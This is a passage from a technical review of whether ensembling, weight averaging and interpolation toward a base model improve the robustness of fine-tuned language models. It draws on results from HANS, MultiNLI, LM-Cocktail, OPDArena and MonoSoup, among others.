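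These ensembles may gain so little because their members share a base model. Fine-tuning on elementary science teaches a model little about physics or law, so its answers in those subjects depend mostly on pre-training. Adapters on the same frozen base are therefore likely to make many of the same mistakes.

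## Do they help on test sets built to expose shortcuts?

Challenge sets concentrate on mistakes that fine-tuned models tend to share, so averaging and ensembling should help less on them than on a new domain. HANS tests for the word-overlap (lexical overlap) shortcut and two narrower versions of it. The subsequence shortcut applies when the hypothesis appears in the premise as an unbroken run of words, as with the premise "The doctor near the actor danced" and the hypothesis "The actor danced". The constituent shortcut applies when that run is also a complete grammatical unit, as with "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

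Half of the 30,000 HANS pairs are entailments, where the shortcuts give the right answer. A model that always predicts entailment therefore scores 50%, and only the other half can show whether a model relies on the shortcuts. HANS has two labels, so researchers count both "neutral" and "contradiction" predictions as non-entailment.

PAWS-QQP tests models trained on QQP to spot duplicate questions. Its developers rearranged the words of QQP questions, which can change their meaning. For example, a pair might be "How do I turn a PDF into a Word file?" and "How do I turn a Word file into a PDF?", which use the same words but are not duplicates.

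### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the data order and the starting values of the classifier layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI's matched validation set. On the HANS pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, they scored between 5% and 55%, with a mean of 28%.

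The table gives accuracy for ten of the constructions in which the right answer is non-entailment.

| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The senators mentioned the artist | The artist mentioned the senators | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| Lexical overlap | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors | The doctors saw the manager | 4 | 76 | 41 |
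| Lexical overlap | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw | The banker called the tourists | 9 | 67 | 33 |
| Lexical overlap | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists | The presidents saw the tourists | 12 | 72 | 45 |
| Lexical overlap | The senators were helped by the managers | The senators helped the managers | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Subsequence | The managers near the scientist shouted | The scientist shouted | 0 | 35 | 12 |
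| Subsequence | The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor | The senator saw the actor | 0 | 23 | 7 |
| Constituent | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor | The senators ran | 14 | 70 | 41 |
| Constituent | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker | The lawyer saw the banker | 2 | 42 | 17 |
| Constituent | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author | The athletes saw the author | 0 | 3 | 0 |

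Two models with almost the same validation score can differ by 66 points in accuracy on a simple swap of subject and object. Combining several models would reduce this chance variation but would not necessarily raise accuracy.

Suppose each model has a 28% chance of labelling a pair correctly, independently of the others. A majority vote of three models is right only 19% of the time, and a vote of five only 14%. The same calculation for MultiNLI, where each model is right 84% of the time, gives 93% for three models. Voting reinforces whatever most of the models already do, so it cannot correct a shortcut they share.

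Real models share many errors, which also limits the gains on ordinary data. All 100 models mislabelled the same 526 of MultiNLI's 9,815 validation pairs. These pairs make up about a third of a typical model's errors, and voting among the 100 cannot correct them. Some have doubtful labels, but others have high word overlap without entailment, which McCoy and colleagues take as further evidence of the shortcut.

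Averaging probabilities differs slightly from voting because a confident minority can outweigh the majority. If three models give "entailment" probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05, the mean is 0.38 and the ensemble correctly answers "non-entailment". For this to happen, at least one model must avoid the shortcut and be more confident than the models that use it. On the passive sentences in the table, the best of the 100 models was right only 4% of the time.

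### Two basins that match two shortcuts

Juneja and colleagues used the same 100 models to test whether reliance on a shortcut corresponds to a model's position in weight space. They proceeded in four steps:

1. Take the five best and five worst models on the lexical-overlap pairs. Interpolate between pairs of them in steps of one tenth, and measure the loss on 512 examples at each point.
2. Measure the convexity gap, defined below, between every two of the 100 models.
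3. Group the models by these gaps.
4. Check whether a model's group predicts its accuracy on HANS.

In the first step, the MultiNLI loss stayed low between two good models or two bad ones, but rose between a good model and a bad one.

Averaging two of the bad models lowered HANS loss considerably but did not reliably raise accuracy. Loss can fall without any answer changing. For example, raising the probability of the right label from 1% to 10% cuts the loss from 4.6 to 2.3, but the answer is still wrong. Averaging may therefore make a model less confident in its shortcut without making it more accurate. Averaging two good models lowered HANS loss only slightly.

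The loss barrier compares points on a line with the line's two ends, so it can miss a bump in the middle. Suppose the loss at five equally spaced points is 0.50, 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.50. The barrier between the ends is zero, since no point is above 0.50, but there is a rise of 0.10 between the two low points. The convexity gap is the largest barrier B on any part of the line:

CG(θ₁, θ₂) = max over γ and β from 0 to 1 of B(γθ₁ + (1 − γ)θ₂, βθ₁ + (1 − β)θ₂)

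In the example, the convexity gap is 0.10. Juneja and colleagues used the gap as the distance for spectral clustering, which groups models with small gaps between them. Each group occupies its own basin, a region of weight space with little or no barrier inside it. They repeated the analysis with 100 models trained on QQP and 48 trained on CoLA, the grammar task. The table gives each group's mean accuracy on MultiNLI and HANS, mean F1 on QQP and PAWS-QQP, and mean Matthews correlation on CoLA.

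| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | MultiNLI (ID) | 84.4 | 83.9 |
| MultiNLI | HANS, lexical overlap | 30.1 | 9.6 |
| QQP | QQP (ID) | 87.9 | 87.2 |
| QQP | PAWS-QQP | 43.6 | 42.4 |
| CoLA | CoLA (ID) | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| CoLA | Sentences from other linguistics papers | 53.7 | 57.6 |

The MultiNLI models in both basins use shortcuts. The 12 models in the smaller basin treat a sentence as a bag of words, and the best of them scored only about 16% on the lexical-overlap pairs. The 88 in the larger basin take more account of sentence structure, but their mean score on these pairs was 30%, which is still worse than guessing. They also tend to predict entailment when the hypothesis is a grammatical unit of the premise, and the models that did best on the constituent pairs were often in the smaller basin.

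A model's position relative to the two groups predicted its HANS accuracy much better than sharpness did, which is further evidence against flat minima as the main explanation of robustness. The convexity gap was also more informative than the ordinary barrier. Groups based on the gap had a correlation of −0.65 with HANS accuracy, even with only 256 examples per measurement, compared with −0.49 for groups based on the barrier.

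General model quality cannot explain the whole pattern. The smaller group also scored half a point lower on MultiNLI, so it may contain worse models. But Juneja and colleagues point out that the groups overlap less on HANS than on MultiNLI, and that models with higher MultiNLI accuracy tend to do worse on the constituent pairs.

The evidence from QQP is weaker. The groups differ by only 1.2 points on PAWS-QQP, and ordinary QQP scores separate them more cleanly. Juneja and colleagues concede that the PAWS-QQP shortcut may not be what distinguishes these two basins. On CoLA, the smaller group is a single model, so the split could be due to chance.

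Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, found where the MultiNLI models differ. They passed text through the early layers of one model and then through the later layers of another. Accuracy barely changed when they switched between a good and a bad model in the early layers, but it fell when they switched after about three-quarters of the layers. They could join two good models, or two bad ones, at any depth with almost no loss of accuracy. This test needs only MultiNLI data, so in principle researchers could use it to detect models with different strategies before averaging them, although Brown and colleagues did not try to sort models automatically.

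### What this means for soups

Two of the 100 MultiNLI models picked at random have a 21% chance of coming from different basins. With five models, the chance of including at least one from the smaller basin is 48%. A uniform soup of models from both basins could land on the barrier between them.

A greedy soup would probably avoid the barrier, since it rejects any model that lowers ID validation accuracy. It would tend to stay in the basin of its first model, the one with the best ID score. For MultiNLI, this would usually be the larger basin, whose models do better on lexical overlap but still use the constituent shortcut. For CoLA, the soup would probably exclude the outlier, which had an average ID score but did better than all the other models on unfamiliar sentences. These are predictions, because Juneja and colleagues interpolated between pairs of models and did not build soups.

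Juneja and colleagues found much smaller barriers between BERT models, and no clear groups, when they trained the classifier layer alone before fine-tuning the full model. But the models were also more alike, so averaging had fewer differing errors to cancel.

Averaging can remove a shortcut if the models do not share it. Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, added artificial shortcuts to SST-2, a movie-review task. In one version, one special token meant "negative" and another meant "positive", whatever the review said. In another, the order of the two tokens decided the label. They fine-tuned BERT-base on each version until it followed the shortcut at least 95% of the time on test reviews.

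Merging six models, each with a different shortcut, reduced accuracy on the shortcut examples to about chance. The merged model also classified ordinary reviews more accurately than the individual models. Training one model on all six datasets removed fewer shortcuts than merging did.

But when two models shared one shortcut and each had another of its own, their average kept the shared shortcut almost intact and lost the others. Runs that differ only in their random seed are closer to this case, since they all learn from the same misleading examples. Zaman and colleagues found that models usually store shared knowledge in similar weights and unshared knowledge in different ones, which may explain why averaging preserves only the shared knowledge.

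One of their experiments complicates this explanation. Two models solved the same shortcut examples using different learned rules, yet averaging their weights still lowered accuracy on those examples. Weight averaging can therefore remove a shortcut even when both models give the same wrong answers, although the shortcut would survive in an output ensemble.

### Ensembles and extra training data

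*An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Liu, Zheng et al., 2020) tested output ensembles on HANS and six other adversarial tests. Some of these tests select sentence pairs in which individual words suggest the wrong label. Others add misspellings or irrelevant phrases, or swap the premise and hypothesis.

They also added three datasets to the original training set, MultiNLI. These were SNLI, ANLI (for which annotators wrote examples that existing models got wrong), and a collection of other language tasks rewritten as inference. The table separates the effect of the added data from that of ensembling.

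| Models | Training data | MultiNLI (ID) | HANS | Mean of seven adversarial tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One RoBERTa-large | MultiNLI | 89.9 | 80.0 | 81.5 |
| One RoBERTa-large | Four datasets | 90.4 | 79.6 | 83.2 |
| Three RoBERTa-large | Four datasets | 90.6 | 77.5 | 82.8 |
| RoBERTa, BERT and XLNet, all large | Four datasets | 90.2 | 80.1 | 83.0 |

The mixed ensemble scored 1.5 points higher than the MultiNLI model on the adversarial tests, but this gain came from the extra training data. The data alone added 1.7 points, and ensembling then lowered the score by 0.2 to 0.4 points. Some of the gain from data does not reflect robustness either, because one of the seven tests consists of difficult SNLI examples, and adding SNLI to the training data brought that test closer to the training distribution. That test accounts for about 0.7 of the 1.7 points.

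The difference is even clearer on ANLI's own test set. RoBERTa-base scored 29.4% after training on MultiNLI and 49.2% after training on all four datasets. When the larger model was trained on all four, ensembling raised or lowered the ANLI score by less than a point.

The three-RoBERTa ensemble lost 2.1 points on HANS. *Generalization in NLI* (Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers, 2021) reports a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1 point between runs of RoBERTa-large on HANS. The drop is therefore larger than normal variation between seeds, but it comes from only one ensemble. The mixed ensemble kept its HANS accuracy even though BERT and XLNet are weaker models, which suggests that models with different pre-training share fewer shortcuts.

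Liu and colleagues had more success training each member against a different shortcut. The shortcuts were word overlap, the hypothesis without its premise, and sentence length. For each one, they trained a simple model that saw only that clue, then weighted each training example by 1 minus the probability that the simple model assigned to the right answer. If the word-overlap model gives the right answer a probability of 90%, the example gets a weight of only 0.1, so the ensemble member learns mostly from examples where word overlap is a poor guide to the answer.

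The three resulting BERT-base models scored 69.2%, 65.7% and 56.9% on HANS, and their ensemble scored 72.5%. An ordinary BERT-base scored 63.8%. The ensemble also scored 84.5% on MultiNLI, slightly more than any of its members, but it did worse than its best member on two other adversarial tests. The study didn't test an ensemble of three ordinary BERT models for comparison. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers measured a standard deviation of 4 points in HANS scores over 16 runs of BERT-base, so the ensemble's 3.3-point lead over its best member on HANS could be luck.

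### Checkpoint averaging and behavioural tests

Checkpoints from one run usually have even more in common than separate runs do. Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2021), in *How Emotionally Stable is ALBERT?*, tested SWA on ALBERT-large, a model related to BERT, fine-tuned on SST-2. They trained ten seeds with SWA and ten without, and compared them on CheckList, which tests specific abilities. Some of its tests use simple sentences with known labels, such as negated praise. Others change a detail that should not affect the answer, such as a person's name, or add a phrase that should move the model's confidence in a known direction.

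One seed did much worse than the rest, and Khurana and colleagues left it out of the main analysis. SWA raised the mean SST-2 validation accuracy of the other nine seeds by about 0.16 points, or between one and two sentences out of 872. The team chose the SWA learning rate for each seed using the same validation set, so even this small gain may be an overestimate.

SWA reduced error rates slightly on most of the CheckList tests. The largest drop was on negated praise with neutral words in the middle, where ordinary models varied most. But two seeds became clearly worse at negation. One of these improved on SST-2, from 94.2% to 94.6%, so its validation score didn't show the decline.

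Averaging did little to increase agreement between seeds on which sentences they got wrong. On simple negated praise, agreement was close to chance with or without SWA. Each run seems to handle negation in its own way, even after averaging within that run.

The models usually agreed on sentences about film genres, but only because they made the same mistake of treating "terrifying" as negative even when it described a horror film. SWA did not correct this. An ensemble of all ten seeds could reduce the negation errors, where the seeds differ, but would probably repeat the horror-film mistake.

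### Larger and newer models

Changing the base model has raised HANS scores far more than averaging has. Using the same training code for each model, Bhargava and colleagues measured 54.0% for BERT-base, 72.0% for BERT-large, 73.1% for RoBERTa-base and 80.0% for RoBERTa-large. RoBERTa-base has the same architecture as BERT-base but had more pre-training. Juneja and colleagues found no clear groups among fine-tuned RoBERTa models, although the barriers between them were about as large as those among the BERT models as a whole. The two-basin pattern may therefore be a sign of limited pre-training.

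In the same comparison, RoBERTa-base scored 57.2% on HANS with an adapter and 73.1% with full fine-tuning, although the adapter model was only about one point less accurate on MultiNLI. The adapter result comes from one run and an older design than LoRA, but it is a reason to test soups of adapters on challenge sets as well as on in-distribution data.

Training for longer can also help. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning BERT-base for more than 10 passes, rather than the usual three, significantly improved its HANS scores. Bhargava and colleagues cite evidence that this works because models slowly learn from the few MultiNLI examples that contradict the shortcuts. On QQP, however, Juneja and colleagues found that models near the edge of the worse basin could move out of it during training, but those near its centre became more firmly fixed. Longer training may therefore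 raise the average score while leaving some runs in the worse basin.

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses "basin" in a different sense, to mean a region where random changes to the weights barely affect performance. Chen and colleagues found that these basins grow with model size, and that fine-tuning forms separate basins for abilities such as mathematics and coding. Larger basins might make it easier to average two runs on the same task, but the definition covers only random changes, and the direction from one fine-tuned model to another is not random. They also found that some harmful kinds of fine-tuning move the weights in nearly the worst possible direction.

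Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, offer indirect evidence that separate training runs have similar effects on current models. They fine-tuned 18 models, including Qwen3.6-27B, on 17 tasks, both with LoRA and with an adapter that adds one fixed vector to each layer. The average change that LoRA made to a model's internal activations had a cosine similarity of 0.64 with the separately trained vector, compared with 0.06 for a LoRA adapter with random weights. If different runs push a model in similar directions, they are less likely to end up in separate basins but also more likely to learn the same shortcuts.

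Gröger and colleagues compared activations, so their result does not rule out loss barriers between models. A more direct test would repeat the 100-seed experiment on a large language model and measure both the convexity gaps and the averaged models' accuracy on a challenge set. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) already uses part of this set-up, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on MultiNLI and testing it on HANS.

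## Does moving a fine-tuned model back toward its base restore robustness?

Base interpolation suits large language models better than it suits BERT or RoBERTa, because large language models can usually attempt a task before fine-tuning. But in studies of these larger models, "OOD" usually means how well a model keeps general abilities, such as following instructions and recalling facts, after training on one subject.

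On this kind of test, moving back toward the base should eventually recover what the model lost in fine-tuning, because the base never lost it. The more important question is how much of the new skill the model keeps. If going halfway back recovered half the loss and gave up half the gain, interpolation would only trade one ability for another.

### How much does narrow fine-tuning lose?

In the OPDArena experiments, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen base models on about 50,000 mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce fixed worked solutions, while reinforcement learning has it write its own solutions and rewards correct answers. The table gives the change from the base model in percentage points.

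| Base model | Supervised, maths | Supervised, general | Reinforcement, maths | Reinforcement, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −2.42 | −0.95 | +5.15 | +1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +9.79 | −4.50 | +6.48 | +0.23 |
| Qwen3-4B | +14.93 | −2.88 | +10.03 | +0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.00 | −2.83 | +14.07 | +0.75 |

Several of the seven general test sets have only a few hundred questions, so Qwen3-8B's mean score has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The drops in the three larger models' scores after supervised fine-tuning are probably real, but the small gains on the general sets after reinforcement learning could be noise.

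Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PEFT-Arena*, measured a much larger loss. They fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 50,000 mathematics examples, which raised its mathematics score by 15.33 points and lowered its general score, the mean of three benchmarks, by 12.74. Nearly two-thirds of that drop came from Natural Questions, which asks for short factual answers. The model's score on it fell from 26.40% to 2.13%, while its scores for instruction-following and general reasoning fell by 8.6 and 5.3 points.

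The model probably still knew many of those facts after learning mathematics, but it may have started to answer short questions with long worked solutions, which a strict scorer marks as wrong. Xu and colleagues give evidence that supervised fine-tuning teaches such habits. Over 99% of their training solutions begin with "Okay" or "Alright", as did every answer sampled from the two supervised models they checked. None of the answers from the matching reinforcement-learning models did. Some of what interpolation restores may therefore be the answer format.

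Reinforcement learning does not always preserve general abilities either. When Huang and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-7B on medicine, the model's general score fell by 3.75 points and its medical score did not improve.

### Supervised fine-tuning goes too far

Xu and colleagues then applied base interpolation to these models, with nine values of the coefficient α from 0 to 2. Values above 1 extrapolate past the trained model, in the direction that training moved the weights. The researchers called a value of α a sweet spot if the resulting model beat the trained model (α = 1) on both mathematics and general abilities. For supervised fine-tuning, the sweet spots were all between the base and the trained model, at tested values from 0.2 to 0.8. For reinforcement learning, they were all beyond the trained model, at tested values from 1.2 to 2.

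The likely reason is that supervised fine-tuning moves the model too far and reinforcement learning does not move it far enough. The learning rate for supervised fine-tuning was ten times that for reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues warn that the learning rate and the length of training can affect where the sweet spots fall, so the contrast between the two methods may depend partly on these settings.

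Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also differ in which predictions they change. Xu and colleagues measured how far each method shifted the model's next-word probabilities, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical predictions. Supervised fine-tuning shifted Qwen3-8B's predictions twice as much as reinforcement learning did on mathematics, and 13 times as much on the general benchmarks. Much of the supervised update therefore affects behaviour unrelated to mathematics, and shrinking the update reduces these side effects.

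Stopping training earlier is not equivalent to moving the fine-tuned model back toward its base. Huang and colleagues compared checkpoints saved during training with models interpolated between the base and the final checkpoint. They found that the two sets followed differently shaped curves and concluded that early stopping cannot reach the best balance between new and old abilities.

Their most detailed results use orthogonal fine-tuning, an adapter method that multiplies frozen weight matrices by trained rotations. They shrank the rotations to move such a model back toward its base.

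| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | General, after maths training | Medicine | General, after medical training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 35.30 | 46.97 | 46.36 | 46.97 |
| Fine-tuned | 46.93 | 44.37 | 48.63 | 42.40 |
| Coefficient 0.8 | 46.93 | 44.82 | 49.17 | 45.76 |
| Coefficient 0.4 | 48.10 | 47.53 | 48.83 | 48.15 |

At 0.4, the model beat the fully fine-tuned one on all four scores and recovered all the general performance lost in fine-tuning. This is much better than a proportional trade-off, although the gains in mathematics and medicine were only 1.2 and 0.2 points.

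Shrinking the rotations worked better than averaging the weights linearly. With a coefficient of 0.3, the rotation method scored 45.77% on mathematics and 48.64% on general abilities, against 43.93% and 43.91% for linear averaging. The comparison is slightly uneven because the rotation method uses the square root of the coefficient, so it keeps about 55% of the rotation rather than 30%. That could explain its higher mathematics score but not its higher general score, since the linearly averaged model kept less of the fine-tuning change and still scored below both the base and the fine-tuned model on general abilities.

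A single coefficient may also be too crude, because later layers had often rotated much more than early ones. Huang and colleagues scaled each layer toward the average rotation of the first five layers, which avoids searching for a coefficient. This gave 47.17% on mathematics and 50.01% on medicine, with general scores of 46.69% and 47.61% respectively.

Linear interpolation seems safer for ordinary weights. In *Thinking at the Right Size*, Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) interpolated between base models and their post-trained versions, including the instruction-following and reasoning versions of Qwen3-4B, and found no sharp loss barriers. This helps explain why interpolated language models keep working, but not why they sometimes outperform both of the original models.

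### A fixed midpoint on nine tasks

In *LM-Cocktail*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest early test on a large language model. They fine-tuned Llama-2-chat-7B separately on nine tasks and averaged each fine-tuned model equally with the base (α = 0.5). They then tested each model on its own task and on 29 others.

| Fine-tuned on | Own task: fine-tuned | Own task: midpoint | Others: base | Others: fine-tuned | Others: midpoint |
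|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 94.42 | 94.46 | 46.80 | 38.58 | 47.73 |
| CommonGen (sentence writing) | 39.20 | 41.22 | 47.48 | 46.90 | 50.88 |
| MultiNLI | 87.90 | 88.88 | 47.10 | 47.49 | 53.53 |
| Winogrande (pronouns) | 75.45 | 77.90 | 46.11 | 47.33 | 50.52 |
| MRPC | 85.78 | 73.77 | 47.11 | 36.45 | 39.56 |
| Natural Questions | 29.09 | 29.25 | 48.21 | 52.19 | 54.58 |
| SQuAD | 86.77 | 85.67 | 48.21 | 49.48 | 51.64 |
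| SST-2 | 95.53 | 96.56 | 46.02 | 38.94 | 41.63 |
| HellaSwag (sentence endings) | 77.20 | 79.00 | 45.74 | 46.10 | 48.95 |

The midpoint between the base and fine-tuned models beat the fine-tuned model on the other tasks in all nine cases, by 4.0 points on average, and on the fine-tuning task in seven. In seven cases the midpoint also beat the base on the other tasks, so interpolation did more than undo forgetting. Only four of the nine fine-tuned models had a lower average score than the base on the other tasks, and the rest had improved.

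Answer format may again explain part of this. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-chat scored 0.00 on Natural Questions and 0.06 on SQuAD, which seems too low for a model that can hold a conversation. It probably wrapped correct answers in extra words. If so, fine-tuning on one short-answer task would help on others, and a midpoint between the original and fine-tuned weights could keep the short format while losing less of the model's other abilities.

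The midpoint clearly failed for MRPC, the paraphrase task. It lost 12 points on MRPC and still did worse than the base on the other tasks. The base, Llama-2-chat, scored only 31.86% on MRPC's yes-or-no question, well below guessing, so it may have pulled the average toward wrong answers. But a weak base is not always a problem, since the midpoint improved on the fine-tuned model on MultiNLI, which has three labels, even though the base was no better than guessing there too.

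Xiao and colleagues repeated the experiment with BGE, a smaller model that turns text into vectors for search. On three retrieval tasks, the midpoint lost only 0.2 to 1.2 points on the task it was trained for but gained 0.7 to 2.5 on the others.

### Preference training and repeated attempts

Preference training teaches a model to give answers that people rate highly, but it also causes a loss of other abilities, often called the alignment tax. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of reducing this loss, mainly on OpenLLaMA-3B. Interpolating between the weights from before and after preference training gave the best balance between preference scores and older abilities. Using different interpolation coefficients for different layers improved the balance further.

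Fine-tuning can also narrow the range of solutions a model tries. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that supervised fine-tuning on reasoning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k for larger k. Averaging a late checkpoint with an early one recovered most of the lost pass@k and also raised pass@1. The early checkpoint came from the same fine-tuning run, so this is closer to checkpoint averaging than to interpolation with the base model.

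Long reinforcement learning can also overshoot. When Huang and colleagues extended full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B from 200 to 500 steps, pass@1 on mathematics rose from 47.57% to 48.93%, but pass@64 fell from 78.57% to 73.63%. Interpolation could recover part of that loss. The reinforcement learning runs in OPDArena, however, benefited from going further.

### Choosing the distance from the weights

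Some methods calculate how far to move back from the weights alone, without any test data. Model Stock does this with two fine-tuned models, multiplying their average update in each layer by 2c/(1 + c), where c is the cosine of the angle between the updates.

This multiplier makes sense if each update consists of a useful part that both updates share and noise that is unrelated between them but equal in size. If each update has a squared length of 1, the shared part has a squared length of c and the noise has a squared length of 1 − c. Averaging the two updates keeps the shared part and halves the squared length of the noise, so the useful fraction of the average's squared length is c/[c + (1 − c)/2] = 2c/(1 + c).

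A team with only one fine-tuned model cannot measure this angle. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues developed MonoSoup for that case. It treats each weight matrix separately:

1. Subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights to get the update Δ. Use singular value decomposition to write Δ as a sum of simple directions of change, with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … (the singular values).
2. Turn the strengths into shares, pᵢ = σᵢ/(σ₁ + σ₂ + …), and calculate exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). This is the effective number of directions: ten equal strengths give 10, and one dominant strength gives a number near 1. Round it to a whole number k.
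3. Put the k strongest directions in Δ_high and the rest in Δ_low.
4. Calculate ρ = (σₖ₊₁/σ₁)², which is large if the strengths fall off slowly, and c = ‖Δ_low‖/‖Δ‖, the relative size of the weak part. The size ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
5. Set λ_low = ρ + (1 − ρ)c and λ_high = 1 − λ_low. The new weights are W₀ + λ_high Δ_high + λ_low Δ_low.

A second version replaces step 2 with a fixed threshold and takes the fewest directions that hold at least 80% of the sum of squared strengths. Suppose the strengths are 4, 2, 1 and 1, so their squares sum to 22. The first two directions hold 20/22, or 91%, so k = 2. Then ρ = (1/4)² = 0.06 and c = √(2/22) = 0.30, which gives λ_low = 0.35 and λ_high = 0.65.

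In this example, the new update is 63% as long as the original. Because the two coefficients add up to 1, MonoSoup never strengthens a direction and almost always shrinks the update. This makes it partly an interpolation toward the base model, so a fair test should compare it with a plain interpolation that moves equally far.

### Are the language tests real shifts?

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on mathematics and multiple-choice questions in three runs with different schedules or lengths. They treated GSM-Plus, GSM8K-Platinum and a mathematics section of MMLU-Pro as out-of-distribution. On the first two, they report gains of 9.2 points over the untuned base, but most of that improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning. MonoSoup improved on the fine-tuned models by 0.7 to 1.1 points on GSM-Plus and 0.9 to 1.9 points on GSM8K-Platinum.

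These tests also provide little evidence about restoring robustness, because fine-tuning had raised the scores on all three. GSM8K-Platinum is a corrected version of GSM8K's test set, and the training mixture included problems derived from GSM8K. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues concede in their appendix that this split varies the difficulty of the problems rather than their source.

They therefore added a multilingual test, MGSM, which consists of GSM8K problems translated into other languages. They tested a version of Qwen3-0.6B that had been fine-tuned only on English mathematics.

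| Test | Base | Fine-tuned | MonoSoup |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM, English | 45.2 | 40.4 | 47.6 |
| MGSM, mean of seven other languages | 30.7 | 29.1 | 31.8 |
| GSM8K | 42.1 | 44.8 | 48.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 31.5 | 32.9 | 33.1 |
| HellaSwag | 37.4 | 37.9 | 37.9 |
| MMLU humanities | 36.7 | 39.8 | 41.9 |
| MMLU social sciences | 47.6 | 52.5 | 55.4 |

The reported average gain on MGSM is 3.3 points, but this includes English, which is not a language shift. Without English, MonoSoup scored 2.7 points above the fine-tuned model and 1.1 above the base. This is the paper's best evidence that moving a fine-tuned language model part of the way back toward its base can restore an ability.

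Fine-tuning lowered the MGSM score most in English, even though the English score on GSM8K rose. Both tests use the same kind of problem but different prompts, so the drop on MGSM may reflect the prompt format more than the language. MGSM has 250 problems per language, so a single run can only produce scores that are multiples of 0.4%. All the base and fine-tuned scores fit this, but five of MonoSoup's eight do not. Those five may be averages over several runs, which would make the comparison less direct.

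The tests on other subjects involve a clearer change of domain. On these, MonoSoup added 2.1 and 2.8 points on the two parts of MMLU and almost nothing on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. Fine-tuning on mathematics had not lowered any of these scores, so the gains did not restore lost performance.

In a further experiment with LoRA, MonoSoup raised the GSM8K score from 31.92% to 32.60% and scores on four MGSM languages by 0.8 to 2.8 points. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues explain that the gains are smaller because a rank-8 LoRA update has at most eight directions per matrix, which leaves few weak ones to reweight. But the untuned base had scored 42.08% on GSM8K under the same protocol, so this fine-tuning run had made the model worse at its own task, and returning fully to the base would have helped more than MonoSoup did.

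None of these language experiments compares MonoSoup with plain interpolation toward the base model. They show that a smaller, reweighted update can work better than the full one, but not that the decomposition is necessary.

### How to choose the coefficient

Many studies try several coefficients and report the one with the best OOD test score. This inflates the result, because the highest of several noisy scores is high partly by luck. Choosing the coefficient this way also requires OOD labels.

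A single sweet spot in OPDArena could easily appear by chance. Xu and colleagues tested seven alternatives to the trained model and looked for any that beat it on both test averages. If all eight models were equally good and their scores differed only by independent noise, at least one alternative would do so about two times in three. Real scores are less independent, since neighbouring models answer the same questions similarly, but a single sweet spot is still weak evidence. The pattern across models is more convincing, with supervised sweet spots consistently below 1 and reinforcement-learning ones above it.

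A fixed coefficient avoids this problem. Xiao and colleagues used 0.5 for all nine tasks instead of tuning it to each result, but the loss on MRPC shows the risk of never checking the coefficient. Validation data from the fine-tuning task would have revealed that loss without any OOD labels. One cautious rule is to set a limit in advance on the drop in ID validation accuracy, then move as far toward the base as that limit allows.

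Engineers who want to keep a model's general abilities know in advance which abilities they care about, so they can use some general benchmarks to choose the coefficient and report results on others. The equivalent for a new domain is to tune the coefficient on one shifted dataset and test the model on another.

Tuning on test data can also favour the baseline. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared the fixed-threshold version of MonoSoup with WiSE-FT on image tasks, choosing WiSE-FT's coefficient by its OOD score. MonoSoup scored 0.1 to 0.8 points higher OOD for three of four CLIP models and 1.0 point lower for the fourth. WiSE-FT's single coefficient for the whole network therefore did almost as well as MonoSoup's separate coefficients for every layer, but choosing it required labels that a real deployment would not have.

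## Can models or adapters from several text domains be averaged to serve a new one?

A company might have separate emotion classifiers for tweets, fairy tales and everyday dialogue, and need to classify news headlines without any labelled examples. It could pick one of the three models, run all three as an output ensemble, or merge their weights. Merging does not require the original training texts, which may be private.

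The plain mean gives every model equal influence on every weight. This is a poor choice for a word that is common in tweets but rare in fairy tales, because the fairy-tale model had few examples to learn a good weight from. RegMean and Fisher-weighted averaging instead give each model more influence over the weights that mattered more on its own training data.

### Merging as linear regression

Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models*, derived RegMean from linear regression. Suppose two linear models have weight vectors w₁ and w₂, and the rows of the matrices X₁ and X₂ are their training inputs. The merged weights w should reproduce each model's outputs on that model's own inputs, so they should minimise

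‖X₁w − X₁w₁‖² + ‖X₂w − X₂w₂‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives G₁(w − w₁) + G₂(w − w₂) = 0, where Gᵢ = XᵢᵀXᵢ. Solving for w gives

w = (G₁ + G₂)⁻¹(G₁w₁ + G₂w₂)

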